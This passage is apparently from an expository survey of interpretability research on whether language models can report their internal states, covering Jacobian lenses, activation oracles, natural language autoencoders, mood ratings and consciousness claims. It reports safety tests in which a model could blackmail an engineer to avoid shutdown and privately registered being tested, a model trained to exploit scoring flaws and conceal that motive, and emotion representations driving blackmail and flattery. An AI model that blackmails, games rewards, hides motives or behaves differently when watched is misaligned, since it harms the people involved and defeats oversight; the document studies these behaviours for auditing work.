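The J-lens has directions only for single tokens, so longer words appear as fragments, such as "black" for "blackmail" and "phot" for "photosynthesis". Gurnee and colleagues partly solved this with a *template lens*, which finds a direction for a longer word from the model's activations at the end of passages that lead up to it. Using these directions to swap "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed the nationality the model gave for the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But even a lens with a direction for every word would produce only a list, without the relations between the words. A list of "dog", "man" and "bite" doesn't show which one is biting the other. Methods that translate activations into whole sentences could show such relations, but the sentences may also include relations that the activations don't represent.

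Because the lens is a linear average, it can also miss a concept that affects words only in combination with other concepts, or whose effects differ so much between contexts that they cancel. In the first third of the layers, its readouts are mostly noise. These layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or they may contain such content in a form that the lens cannot read.

A more basic objection is that Gurnee and colleagues looked for reportable states with a method that selects states for their effect on words. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long raise a version of this objection in their commentary. Gurnee and colleagues found that later parts of the network amplify word directions more than other directions, and that certain attention heads pass word directions on to many positions. Butlin and colleagues reply that a method that picks directions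 for their effect on later output would likely find influential ones, even if they had little else in common.

The objection is strongest against the experiments on naming and amplification. It explains much less of the spider result, because the way the lens is constructed does not ensure that replacing "spider" with "ant" will produce "6".

A model can also be ready to say a word without being able to report an internal state. When it says "spider", it may be describing the animal in the question without representing anything about itself. Gurnee and colleagues injected the direction for "lightning" into a question about injected thoughts. The model named lightning when it reached the point of identifying the thought, but not earlier in its answer, so the direction didn't make it say the word at every opportunity. But the experiment tested only whether the model could name the injected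 thought, which is weaker evidence of introspection than detecting that a thought had been injected.

### The comparison with the brain's workspace

The paper's title refers to *global workspace theory*, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to this theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all the processors, including those that produce speech. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed a version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux, wrote another of the commentaries.

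Dehaene and Naccache look for two properties in a conscious machine. One is *global availability*, the ability to select a piece of information and use it flexibly. They think the J-space clearly provides this, and they find it striking that it emerged from training without anyone designing it. The other is *self-monitoring*, for which they see only preliminary signs.

One of those signs appeared when Gurnee and colleagues told the model not to think of something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. "Damn" appeared in the J-lens in 82% of trials, and words beginning with "fail" in 93%. The rates were 30% and 17% in the version of the model that had not yet learned to act as an assistant. They concede that the instruction itself might have evoked the words. Their data can't easily settle this, because the forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial, leaving hardly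 any trials without it for comparison.

Dehaene and Naccache also expected *ignition*, a sudden all-or-nothing entry into the workspace. To test for this, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model inputs that blended two country names in varying proportions. Activations followed the proportions smoothly in early layers, but mostly settled on one country or the other from about 38% of the way through the network. This resembles ignition, though the rest of the activation settled almost as sharply as the J-space part.

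A human workspace is usually thought to hold three or four items. About 25 word directions are active at once in the J-space, but many of them overlap in meaning. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at any point, and one or two in any single layer.

The J-space differs considerably from the brain's workspace. Signals in the brain's workspace circulate and sustain themselves, whereas information in a language model passes through the layers once for each token. The J-space also has no dedicated units, and the model has no body or lasting memory of events. Butlin and colleagues add that the theory describes a single workspace coordinating separate modules. They accept that the model has a privileged set of representations, but want more evidence that these form one connected system. For questions about report, it is enough that such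 a set exists, whether or not it resembles a brain.

### Properties that guide behaviour outside the J-space

These results imply that a model is ready to put some of its representations into words, while many others guide its behaviour without being ready to report. Gurnee and colleagues found a clear example in texts with lines of fixed width. To continue such a text, a model has to keep track of roughly how long each line is. Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines in about the right places, but almost no numbers appeared in the J-lens as it read. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared at 20 positions and the model answered "46". Swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". The swap didn't affect where the model broke lines.

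That last result is weak evidence by itself, because a swap does almost nothing when there are no numbers to exchange. The absence of the numbers is better evidence, since the same lens showed them when the question required them. Grammatical tense gave a similar result. A past-tense sentence moved a tense probe by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

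In another case, the information was in the J-space, but one task didn't seem to depend on it. Sonnet 4.5 read passages in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The swap applied only to the tokens of the question, so the model could still have drawn on the J-space at the tokens of the passage. The experiment shows that answering the questions and continuing the passage use the information differently, but it doesn't rule out that the continuation also uses the J-space.

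Something similar may explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku said that it had carried a 1. When Sonnet 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, swapping the directions for 4 or 17 had almost no effect on its answer, which suggests that the first addition happens outside the J-space and only its result, 21, enters. Dehaene and Naccache also suspect a link with Haiku's false account of its addition, though they note that the evidence is still limited. If they are right, the model could readily report its result but not the steps that led to it.

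The line-length example shows that a question can bring information into the J-space. A correct answer of "46" therefore doesn't show that the count was ready for report while the model was reading the line. A count is also easier to recover than a method, because the model can measure the text again, but the text contains no record of how the network added two numbers.

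## A second model that translates activations into text

When researchers can't rely on a model's description of its own processing, they can train another model to describe its activations. This translator can write whole sentences, whereas the Jacobian lens produces only lists of words. But the translator is also a language model with its own knowledge, so it can write a plausible description even when the activations don't support it.

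### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced the name in 2025, and Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, explain how the method works. The model under study, called the *target*, reads a prompt, and researchers record its activations at one layer. They then give the oracle a question, preceded by placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, they inject the direction of one recorded activation h into the oracle's own activation r:

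r′ = r + ‖r‖ · h/‖h‖.

The injected vector is as long as r, which keeps the result in a range the oracle can handle.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples, including questions about the target's instructions, yes-or-no questions, and requests to predict the text around an activation. Researchers have to know the right answers in advance, so they can't directly train an oracle to report something nobody has yet found in a network.

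### Natural language autoencoders

A *natural language autoencoder* needs no labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target together. One copy, the translator, receives an activation in place of a token in its prompt and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the translator for descriptions that lead to a close match, and adjusts the reconstructor to make the match closer. The measure of success is

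share of variance recovered = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, h̄ is the average activation, and E stands for an average over many activations. A reconstructor that always produced the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

This measure does not require the descriptions to be readable English, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked it to read a text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end. After this stage, the pairs typically recovered 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. Further training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models they studied. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the pairs did not depend much on codes hidden in the exact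 wording.

The descriptions contained many false details, such as quotations that appeared nowhere in the text. Claims about the general subject were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. As the match improved during training, the descriptions became somewhat more informative, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same.

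### An unspoken suspicion of being tested

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run of this test, the model decided against blackmail, and its written reasoning never mentioned that it might be in a test. But the translations of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

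To measure how common this was, the researchers translated the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any translation indicated that the model thought it was being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports flags in 16% of runs of a coding test that gave the model chances to take destructive actions, although the model never voiced a suspicion of being tested in those runs. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

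Nobody can directly observe whether the model suspected a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should affect such a suspicion. They first compared tests with real use. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses had flags, and in seven of those evaluations the model never voiced a suspicion. Next, they made a vector from the difference between prompts that told the model it was being tested and prompts that didn't. On all six evaluations they tried, adding this vector to the activations made flags more common and subtracting it made them less common. Finally, they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. Flags became less common or stayed equally common in every case, though several of the differences could be due to chance.

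These results show that something in the activations differs between tests and real use and that the translations depend on it, but it need not be a suspicion of being tested. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a state representing only how artificial a prompt looks would respond to all three changes in the same way. The scoring adds to this doubt because it counted the phrase "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness of being tested, and a model can recognise a benchmark's format without considering whether anyone is testing it.

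The steering result is also weaker evidence than it appears, because adding a vector for "testing" puts that concept into the activations given to the translator. The result shows mainly that the translator can detect the concept when it is present.

The 26% figure doesn't show that the model was suspicious throughout a quarter of its responses, because a response was flagged if even one of its 50 translations mentioned a test. If each translation independently had a 0.6% chance of mentioning one, about 26% of responses would be flagged (1 − 0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 0.26). The low rate in real use does suggest that the flags are not just random errors.

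The method also missed some suspicions. In the blackmail test, the model voiced suspicion more often than the translations indicated it. This was partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response, but even the translations of tokens right next to a voiced suspicion did not mention it. Translations that show no suspicion are therefore poor evidence that the model suspected nothing.

### Answering without the activations

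A translation may describe only the text that the target read, which researchers have already. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, checked for this in two earlier kinds of translator. The standard benchmark asks, for example, for the currency of a country mentioned in the text. As an *input-only baseline*, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question, but no activations. These are the average scores:

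| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Translator trained to answer questions about activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Untrained translator | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The translators had to get their information about the text from the activations, so their scores show that the activations preserve the input. But the benchmark can't show that a translator reports anything the target model has added to the input.

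Li and colleagues therefore tested the translators on facts that only the target had learned. They trained the target on biographies of invented people with invented attributes, such as a favourite food, and then asked the translators about these people. Both translators scored 0.00 on all six attributes. The trained translator had done much better with real attributes that suited each person's name, identifying the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled those attributes among the people and trained the target on the result, its accuracy fell to 3%. The translator's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so it had apparently been guessing from the names.

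In the reverse experiment, the researchers taught the invented facts to the translators but not to the target. The translators' answers matched the invented facts 12–50% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these matches were probably lucky guesses. But the target had never encountered the invented facts, so the answers must have come from the translators.

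The zeros are harder to interpret because the target's activations may have contained little about the invented attributes that any method could read. In a later version of the experiment, a probe on those activations identified only 18–38% of the attributes.

Translators do better when a planted fact can be expressed in their vocabulary. Torrielli and colleagues used targets trained to keep one of 20 ordinary words secret. They recorded each target's activations as it read prompts such as "Hint me", and asked four oracles for the word. The prompts were the same for every word, so a method without the activations could be right at most 5% of the time. The oracles named the word in 22–43% of trials, and picked it from a list of all 20 in 53–65%. An oracle can therefore report something that the target's input doesn't contain.

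The source of a translator's information also matters in Anthropic's most practical test, an audit of a model it had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers and to conceal this motive. An auditing agent that could read translations discovered the motive in 12–15% of audits without seeing the model's training data, compared with less than 3% when it had only other tools. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had made the translator from a copy of the same model, so it had also learned about the flaws. To find the source, researchers could give this translator activations from a model without this training. If it still mentioned the flaws, the information would be coming from the translator itself. Its output could still help an auditor, but it wouldn't show what the activations represented.

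### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation while misdescribing what the activation does. Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition can serve as an example. Suppose that a translator reads the model's activation just before it answers 36 + 59, and writes one of these descriptions:

- "Adding 36 and 59. The last digit is 5, from a memorised pairing of 6 and 9."
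- "Adding 36 and 59. The last digit is 5, after carrying the 1."

If the activation contains only the problem and the last digit, a reconstructor can rebuild it equally well from either description, but only the first matches the mechanism that Anthropic's researchers found. The translator might well produce the second, because the translator is a copy of a model that gave the same explanation. An intervention could distinguish between the two descriptions. If the activation contained a carried 1, removing it should change the answer from 95 to 85.

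Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran interventions of this kind by editing the descriptions. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the line break indicated that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added their difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

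That edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely, so another experiment is more informative. The user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and made a vector from the difference. This vector increased the share of odd answers more than a random vector did, although the edit had not mentioned odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice but object that the vector may work like a new instruction saying that even numbers are penalised. The model would respond to such an instruction whether the original state was a belief about rewards or something else.

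*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that readers will understand the descriptions correctly. The proof uses word swaps. Suppose that a translator swapped "rewarded" and "penalised" in every description, and that the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation. The score would be the same, but a human reader would be wrong every time.

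Denamganaï also tested how much a reader can learn from the translations. A language model read a translation from a conversation and had to pick the true account of that conversation from a list in which every other account had one or two details wrong. On a scale where 0% is no better than with a translation from another conversation and 100% is perfect, it scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. When it read the conversation itself, it scored 92–100%.

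The false details were about the conversation, so this comparison favours the transcript. A further test was about the model's processing, specifically whether a hint in the prompt had caused its answer to a multiple-choice question. Denamganaï determined this by running each question without the hint. A linear probe could find this information in the activations, but the translations never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read Qwen's translations scored at most 8%. Models often omit this cause from their own written reasoning too.

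### Confidence and blind spots

An oracle's answer doesn't indicate how likely it is to be right. Torrielli and colleagues compared several ways to measure this on the secret-word task. The AUROC scores show how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones on the four oracles:

| Measure of confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 0.40–0.53 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.72–0.89 |
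| Probability of the chosen word when the oracle must pick from 20 | 0.92–0.96 |

The written numbers were useless, and one oracle wrote "100" almost every time. Agreement was more informative, differing from actual accuracy by an average of 6 to 18 percentage points, depending on the oracle. The best measure requires a list of possible answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown secret doesn't have.

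An oracle can also be bad at detecting one particular concept. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a hidden word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained a separate oracle on the activations of each copy. The oracles were worst at finding the word that their own copy had been trained to hide. In the clearest condition, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on copies with other words and 35% for the oracle trained on a copy with the same word. The differences were smaller for copies trained to refuse requests for the word.

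The oracles with blind spots still had information about the hidden word. Probes could identify the word from the oracles' activations, and undoing what the oracles had learned in layers 18 to 23 made them more likely to say it. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while the "moon" oracle did the reverse. The "leaf" oracle probably learned to ignore traces of "leaf" because they were present throughout its training but didn't help it answer the training questions.

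Natural language autoencoders could develop similar blind spots. The reconstructor can learn to add whatever all the activations have in common, so including it in the translation doesn't improve the reconstruction. A motive that affected everything a model did might therefore be missing from the translations.

### Checking one claim at a time

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested individual claims by a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Its reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto replaced one claim at a time with a false alternative and measured how far the score fell. The score fell noticeably for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because a similar check detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time. The score held up under paraphrasing but dropped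 sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it reflects the general subject much more than the details.

Dingeto found another problem in small artificial networks, where the facts were known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the translator and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false statements that the reconstructor relied on. For example, the translator might write "the guest is a baker" whenever a story takes place in winter, and the reconstructor would infer winter from it. A separately trained reconstructor exposed these codes, since it relied on 8–23% of these statements, compared with 53–89% for the original. But private codes don't explain every failure. Denamganaï found that a reconstructor from another model family was no worse than Qwen's own at telling true accounts from false ones.

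Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model so that claims about chosen facts are easy to check. As the small model Pythia-160M continued its training, it was also trained to help simple classifiers predict these facts from its activations. A new probe then separated the translator's true claims from its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without this training. When an adversary edited explanations to include lies while keeping the reconstruction score high, the probe still detected the lies (0.95), but a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance (0.51).

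This lets researchers check some claims, but only those about facts they choose in advance. The new translators still stated these facts correctly only 44–46% of the time.

### Three checks before a translation counts as evidence

A translation is good evidence of what a model represents only if it provides information beyond what the input reveals, comes from a translator that can report a known planted fact, and holds up when researchers intervene on the state it describes. To check the first condition for suspicion of being tested, another model could read only the transcript and judge whether Opus 4.6 probably suspects a test. The blackmail scenario would look staged to many readers. If this model's judgements predicted the flags as well as the activations did, the translations would add little to the transcript.

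Researchers could plant a known fact in a model by training it to treat any conversation that mentions a certain city as a test. They could then check whether a translator without this training reports a suspicion of being tested in those conversations and not in others. The translator couldn't infer the suspicion from the text, because the city would be chosen at random.

To test whether the model uses the state, researchers could change "constructed scenario" to "real situation" in the description, rebuild an activation from each version, and add the difference to the model's activations during the blackmail test. If suspicion that the scenario was staged was influencing the model's decision, the rate of blackmail should change more than it does with random vectors of the same length. If the rate doesn't change, the model may have recognised that the scenario was staged without acting on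 that, or the edit may have missed the state that affected its decision.

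## Reports of moods and of consciousness

Researchers checked Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its addition by tracing how it computed the sums. It is unclear what they should trace to check a model's report that it is happy, or that it has no experiences, because nobody knows which internal state would make the report true. Models have also learned to talk about moods from people's descriptions of their own moods, and many have had further training in how to talk about themselves.

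### Rating happiness from 0 to 9

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, treated a mood as a direction in a model's activations. To find the direction for happiness, they compared Llama 3.2 3B's activations when told to be happy and when told to be sad as it answered neutral questions, such as how photosynthesis works. They did the same for interest, focus and impulsivity.

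In the paper's first version, Llama held 40 ten-turn conversations about everyday matters with a simulated user. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked Llama to rate "how happy you are right now" from 0 to 9. They compared the rating with a probe reading taken from Llama's latest reply, which it had written before the question.

The answers hardly varied. Out of ten possible numbers, Llama used between 1.1 and 3.9 on average, depending on the mood. Martorell and Bianchi therefore calculated a finer rating from the probability of each digit:

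rating = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9).

If a model gives "7" a probability of 60% and "8" a probability of 40%, it will usually answer "7", but its calculated rating, the average weighted by probability, is 7.4. The calculated ratings had rank correlations with the probe readings of 0.76 for interest, 0.68 for happiness, 0.51 for impulsivity and 0.40 for focus. Adding a mood's direction to the activations also moved that mood's rating in the expected direction. Across the range tested, the rating moved by 1.5 to 3.2 points for three of the moods and by about half a point for impulsivity. The probabilities therefore carried information about the state, but a user who saw only the digit would have learned little about it.

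It is less clear that this state is a mood. The instructions for the happy condition told the model to feel happy and to use warm, encouraging phrasing, so the direction may represent a cheerful style of writing. Llama could then have rated itself by the tone of its last reply, as anyone reading the conversation could.

### How the question changes the state

The latest version of the paper covers eight models and 100 conversations with each. It adds a reading at the point where the model begins its answer to the rating question, and another at the point where it begins its next ordinary reply if nobody asks. The difference between them measures what the question does:

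displacement = (average reading after the question − average reading without it) / standard deviation of the readings without it.

The question shifted the readings and made them vary less. For the median combination of model and mood, they varied a fifth as much after the question as without it. The ratings tracked the state after the question, though only loosely for some moods, with average correlations of 0.44 for happiness, 0.39 for interest, 0.12 for focus and 0.10 for impulsivity. Martorell and Bianchi now warn against relying on numerical ratings, because asking for one can change the state it is supposed to measure.

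The two versions are compatible. If the question pushes every conversation's reading towards the same value but partly preserves the order of the readings, the ratings can still show in which conversations the model was "happier". But a rating of 7 would then describe a state that the question helped produce. Claude Sonnet 4.5's line counts raised a similar problem, since the numbers appeared in its J-space only when someone asked for them.

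### Whose emotion the model represents

Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic have studied emotion concepts in Claude without relying on ratings. According to Martorell and Bianchi, Sofroniew's team found in 2026 that representations of these concepts influence the model's preferences and behaviour, including blackmail, flattering the user and exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The team also steered the emotions the model expressed by changing its activations.

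By Harding's criteria, this is evidence that the model represents emotion concepts, because it uses the information in them. It isn't evidence about self-reports, since a concept can affect what a model does without the model reporting anything about itself. It also doesn't show that the model feels anything. A novelist deciding what a desperate character will do next has to represent the desperation, but can stay calm while doing so.

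The comparison with a novelist fits because Sofroniew and colleagues also found that emotion probes respond to the emotions of any character in the text. If a user describes a bereavement, a high reading for sadness may reflect the user's sadness. Similarly, adding the happiness direction might raise Llama's rating of anybody's happiness. If so, the steering experiment would not show that Llama was reporting on itself. Researchers could test this by adding the direction and asking Llama how happy the user seems.

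### Misleading examples

In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), Konrad tested whether other parts of a prompt can change a report while the state it describes stays the same. Konrad made vectors for joy, anger, fear and calm in three open models. Each model answered 20 versions of the question "How do you feel right now?" with each vector added. Then, with no vector added, the model had to predict how it would answer under one of them, such as joy. In the misleading condition, the prompt included four answers the model had given under a different vector, such as anger, with no indication of where they came from.

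The score compares the words in the prediction with those in the two real answers:

source pull = similarity to the anger answer − similarity to the joy answer.

Without examples, the average score was negative (−0.025 to −0.012), so the predictions were slightly closer to the right answer. With the misleading examples, it rose to 0.030 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.044 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.114 for Llama 3.1 8B. Eight examples had a larger effect than four. The effect almost disappeared when the prompt correctly labelled the examples as anger, but it returned in Gemma and Llama when the prompt falsely labelled them as joy.

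Konrad concludes that a correct self-report in one prompt is not enough, and that benchmarks should also check whether the report stays correct when the examples change. That requirement is sensible, but these models were barely accurate even without misleading examples. They scored about −0.02, while a perfect prediction would have scored between −0.75 and −0.96. The effect of the misleading examples was also small. In one case that Konrad calls representative, the pull was 0.087, equivalent to one shared word between two sentences of that length.

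The models also made their predictions with no vector active, so they had no altered state to detect. A model that has to guess its own answer in an unfamiliar condition may reasonably rely on examples. A more direct test would add the joy vector while the model rates its current happiness, and then change only the examples.

### Claims of experience

For consciousness, there is not even an agreed probe to check reports against. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) instead studied when models claim to have experiences. Several theories of consciousness give an important role to processes that feed back on themselves, so the researchers told seven models to focus on their own focus and keep feeding their output back into their input. They then asked the models what the "direct subjective experience"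 was, if any, and had another model judge whether each answer claimed one.

There were three comparison conditions, and 50 trials of each condition for every model. Claude 4 Opus behaved so differently that it needs its own column:

| Before the question, the model | Six other models | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Focused on its own focus | 66–100% | 100% |
| Wrote a history of the Roman Empire | 0% | 82% |
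| Generated ideas about consciousness | 0–2% | 22% |
| Did nothing | 0% | 100% |

Berg and colleagues argue that the topic of consciousness alone cannot explain the claims, because generating ideas about consciousness produced hardly any such claims. But their main prompt also differs from the others in telling the model to stay with the present state "without diverting into abstract, third-person explanations". The usual denial, that a language model has no subjective experience, is such an explanation, so a model that follows the instruction can give little except a first-person description. Adding the instruction to the other prompts would show how much of the effect it causes.

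In Llama 3.3 70B, Berg and colleagues then suppressed or amplified sparse autoencoder features whose labels mention deception or role-play. After the self-referential prompt, they asked the model whether it was conscious. It said yes in 96% of trials when they suppressed a random selection of these features, and in 16% when they amplified them. On TruthfulQA, the test about common misconceptions, the model scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. Berg and colleagues suggest that the models may be role-playing when they deny having experiences rather than when they claim them.

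One of their controls counts against this interpretation of ordinary denials. When they suppressed the same features after the three comparison prompts, the model still never claimed to have experiences. If the features had been sustaining an act, the denials should have stopped. Berg and colleagues could reply that the model has an experience to report only after the self-referential prompt, but then its ordinary denials would be honest.

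They also found that different models described the self-referential state in similar terms, which they consider hard to explain as role-play. The average similarity between sets of five adjectives was 0.657, but it was 0.628 after the Roman history. A prompt about focus would also lead most writers to choose similar words. They acknowledge that models might imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as role-play. Suppressing features for deception would not stop that kind of imitation.

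### Whether models treat their denials as true

In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) tested ordinary denials more directly. They asked models from three families 51 general questions, such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?" They also asked each question about humans and about language models in general.

To find out whether a model treated its answers as true, they trained classifiers on its activations at the end of questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. In some of the training examples, the model had instructions to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the truth, so the classifier could not succeed just by predicting the model's next word. Each cell of the table gives the average probability of "yes" from the model, followed by the probability from the most reliable classifier:

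| Model | Humans | Language models | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.16 / 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.18 / 0.17 | 0.23 / 0.21 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.96 / 0.94 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.10 / 0.10 |

The models said that humans are conscious and that they themselves are not, and the classifier gave no clear sign that these denials were untruthful. When instructions forced Qwen to answer "yes", it did so almost every time, but the classifier's probability that Qwen is sentient stayed below 0.35. Two other kinds of classifier mostly matched the forced answer, but Kaiser and Enderby consider them less reliable.

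The forced answers don't rule out that a classifier ignores the instruction and predicts what the model would normally say, which may differ from what the model treats as true. A better check uses questions on which a model's normal answer is probably a lie. For example, models may have learned to deny knowing how to assemble a firearm, although they very likely do know. Kaiser and Enderby report that their classifiers can detect such denials. This makes it less likely that training has taught the models to hide a belief that they are conscious.

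Some questions also failed to test what they were meant to. GPT-OSS-20B answered "yes" to 71% of questions about senses such as hearing and smell, which it doesn't have. The models' written reasoning showed that they sometimes took "you" to mean the user or people in general. A classifier cannot correct for this, because the model may be giving a truthful answer to a different question.

Even a perfect classifier of this kind would show only that the model represents its answer as true. A model trained on thousands of statements that language models have no feelings could represent "I have no feelings" as true in the same way as "humans can get bruises", without drawing on its own state. Its denial would then be sincere whether or not it had feelings. A model trained on texts that describe language models as conscious might claim to have experiences just as sincerely.

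The two studies' findings therefore conflict less than their titles suggest, because the researchers asked models about consciousness in different circumstances. Kaiser and Enderby offer two explanations. The features that Berg and colleagues suppressed might maintain what a model learned in later training, so that suppressing them changes what the model believes instead of revealing it. Or the self-referential prompt might create states that the model interprets as experience. They propose applying truth classifiers after such a prompt. If the classifiers indicated that a claim of experience was untruthful, this would be strong evidence of role-play, but a claim classified as truthful could still be mistaken.

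### Training models to answer questions about themselves

Consciousness scientists rely heavily on self-reports. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, cite a survey in which they preferred people's own reports to behavioural or neural measures of conscious perception. Perez and Long regard current models' reports as nearly worthless for this purpose, because a model may be imitating human writing or repeating what its training rewarded. They propose making the reports more informative in three stages:

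1. Train a model to answer many kinds of questions about itself that researchers can check, such as how likely it is to get a question right.
2. Test it on new kinds of checkable questions, to see whether it has learned a general ability to report its states.
3. Ask it about states that nobody can check directly, such as pain, desire or consciousness.

The training should also reward true answers in general and avoid rewarding any particular answer about consciousness. Filtering the training data could reduce imitation of human self-reports. Perez and Long would then check whether answers are consistent across contexts and similar models, and whether a model keeps its answer when given evidence against it. Finally, they would look for an internal state that plausibly causes the report. For a report of pain, this might be a prediction of low reward.

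The argument is weak at the step from the second stage to the third. In the first stage, a model that reports being certain and then gets the answer wrong receives a correction, so its use of "certain" comes to depend on whatever internal state predicts a correct answer. Nobody can correct its use of "pain" in this way, because nobody knows when the word would apply. The model might report its uncertainty from an internal state and still answer questions about pain from what people have written.

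Perez and Long hope that the ability will carry over to such questions, but they don't claim to have shown it. Later evidence is mixed. Plunkett and colleagues' training improved reports about new characters, but the questions were of the same kind as those used in training. The vectors for risk-taking and insecure code rarely produced correct self-descriptions on each other's task.

Filtering also has a drawback. A model that had never read a description of pain could not be imitating one, but it would lack the word "pain". If it knew the word, it would have learned it from people, along with what they typically say about pain. Brandom requires anyone who reports a mental state to know how to reason with the word for it, but meeting this requirement would not show that the word refers to anything inside the model.

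Perez and Long also warn that the training could change the states it is meant to reveal, which would be a more lasting version of the problem with the mood ratings. Their method is of no use to people who are certain that only living organisms can be conscious, because they would reject any claim of experience from a model.

The proposal could still give a useful negative result. If a model trained to report its uncertainty and its decision weights could not report an injected concept, or some other checkable state it was not trained to report, there would be little reason to believe what it said about pain.
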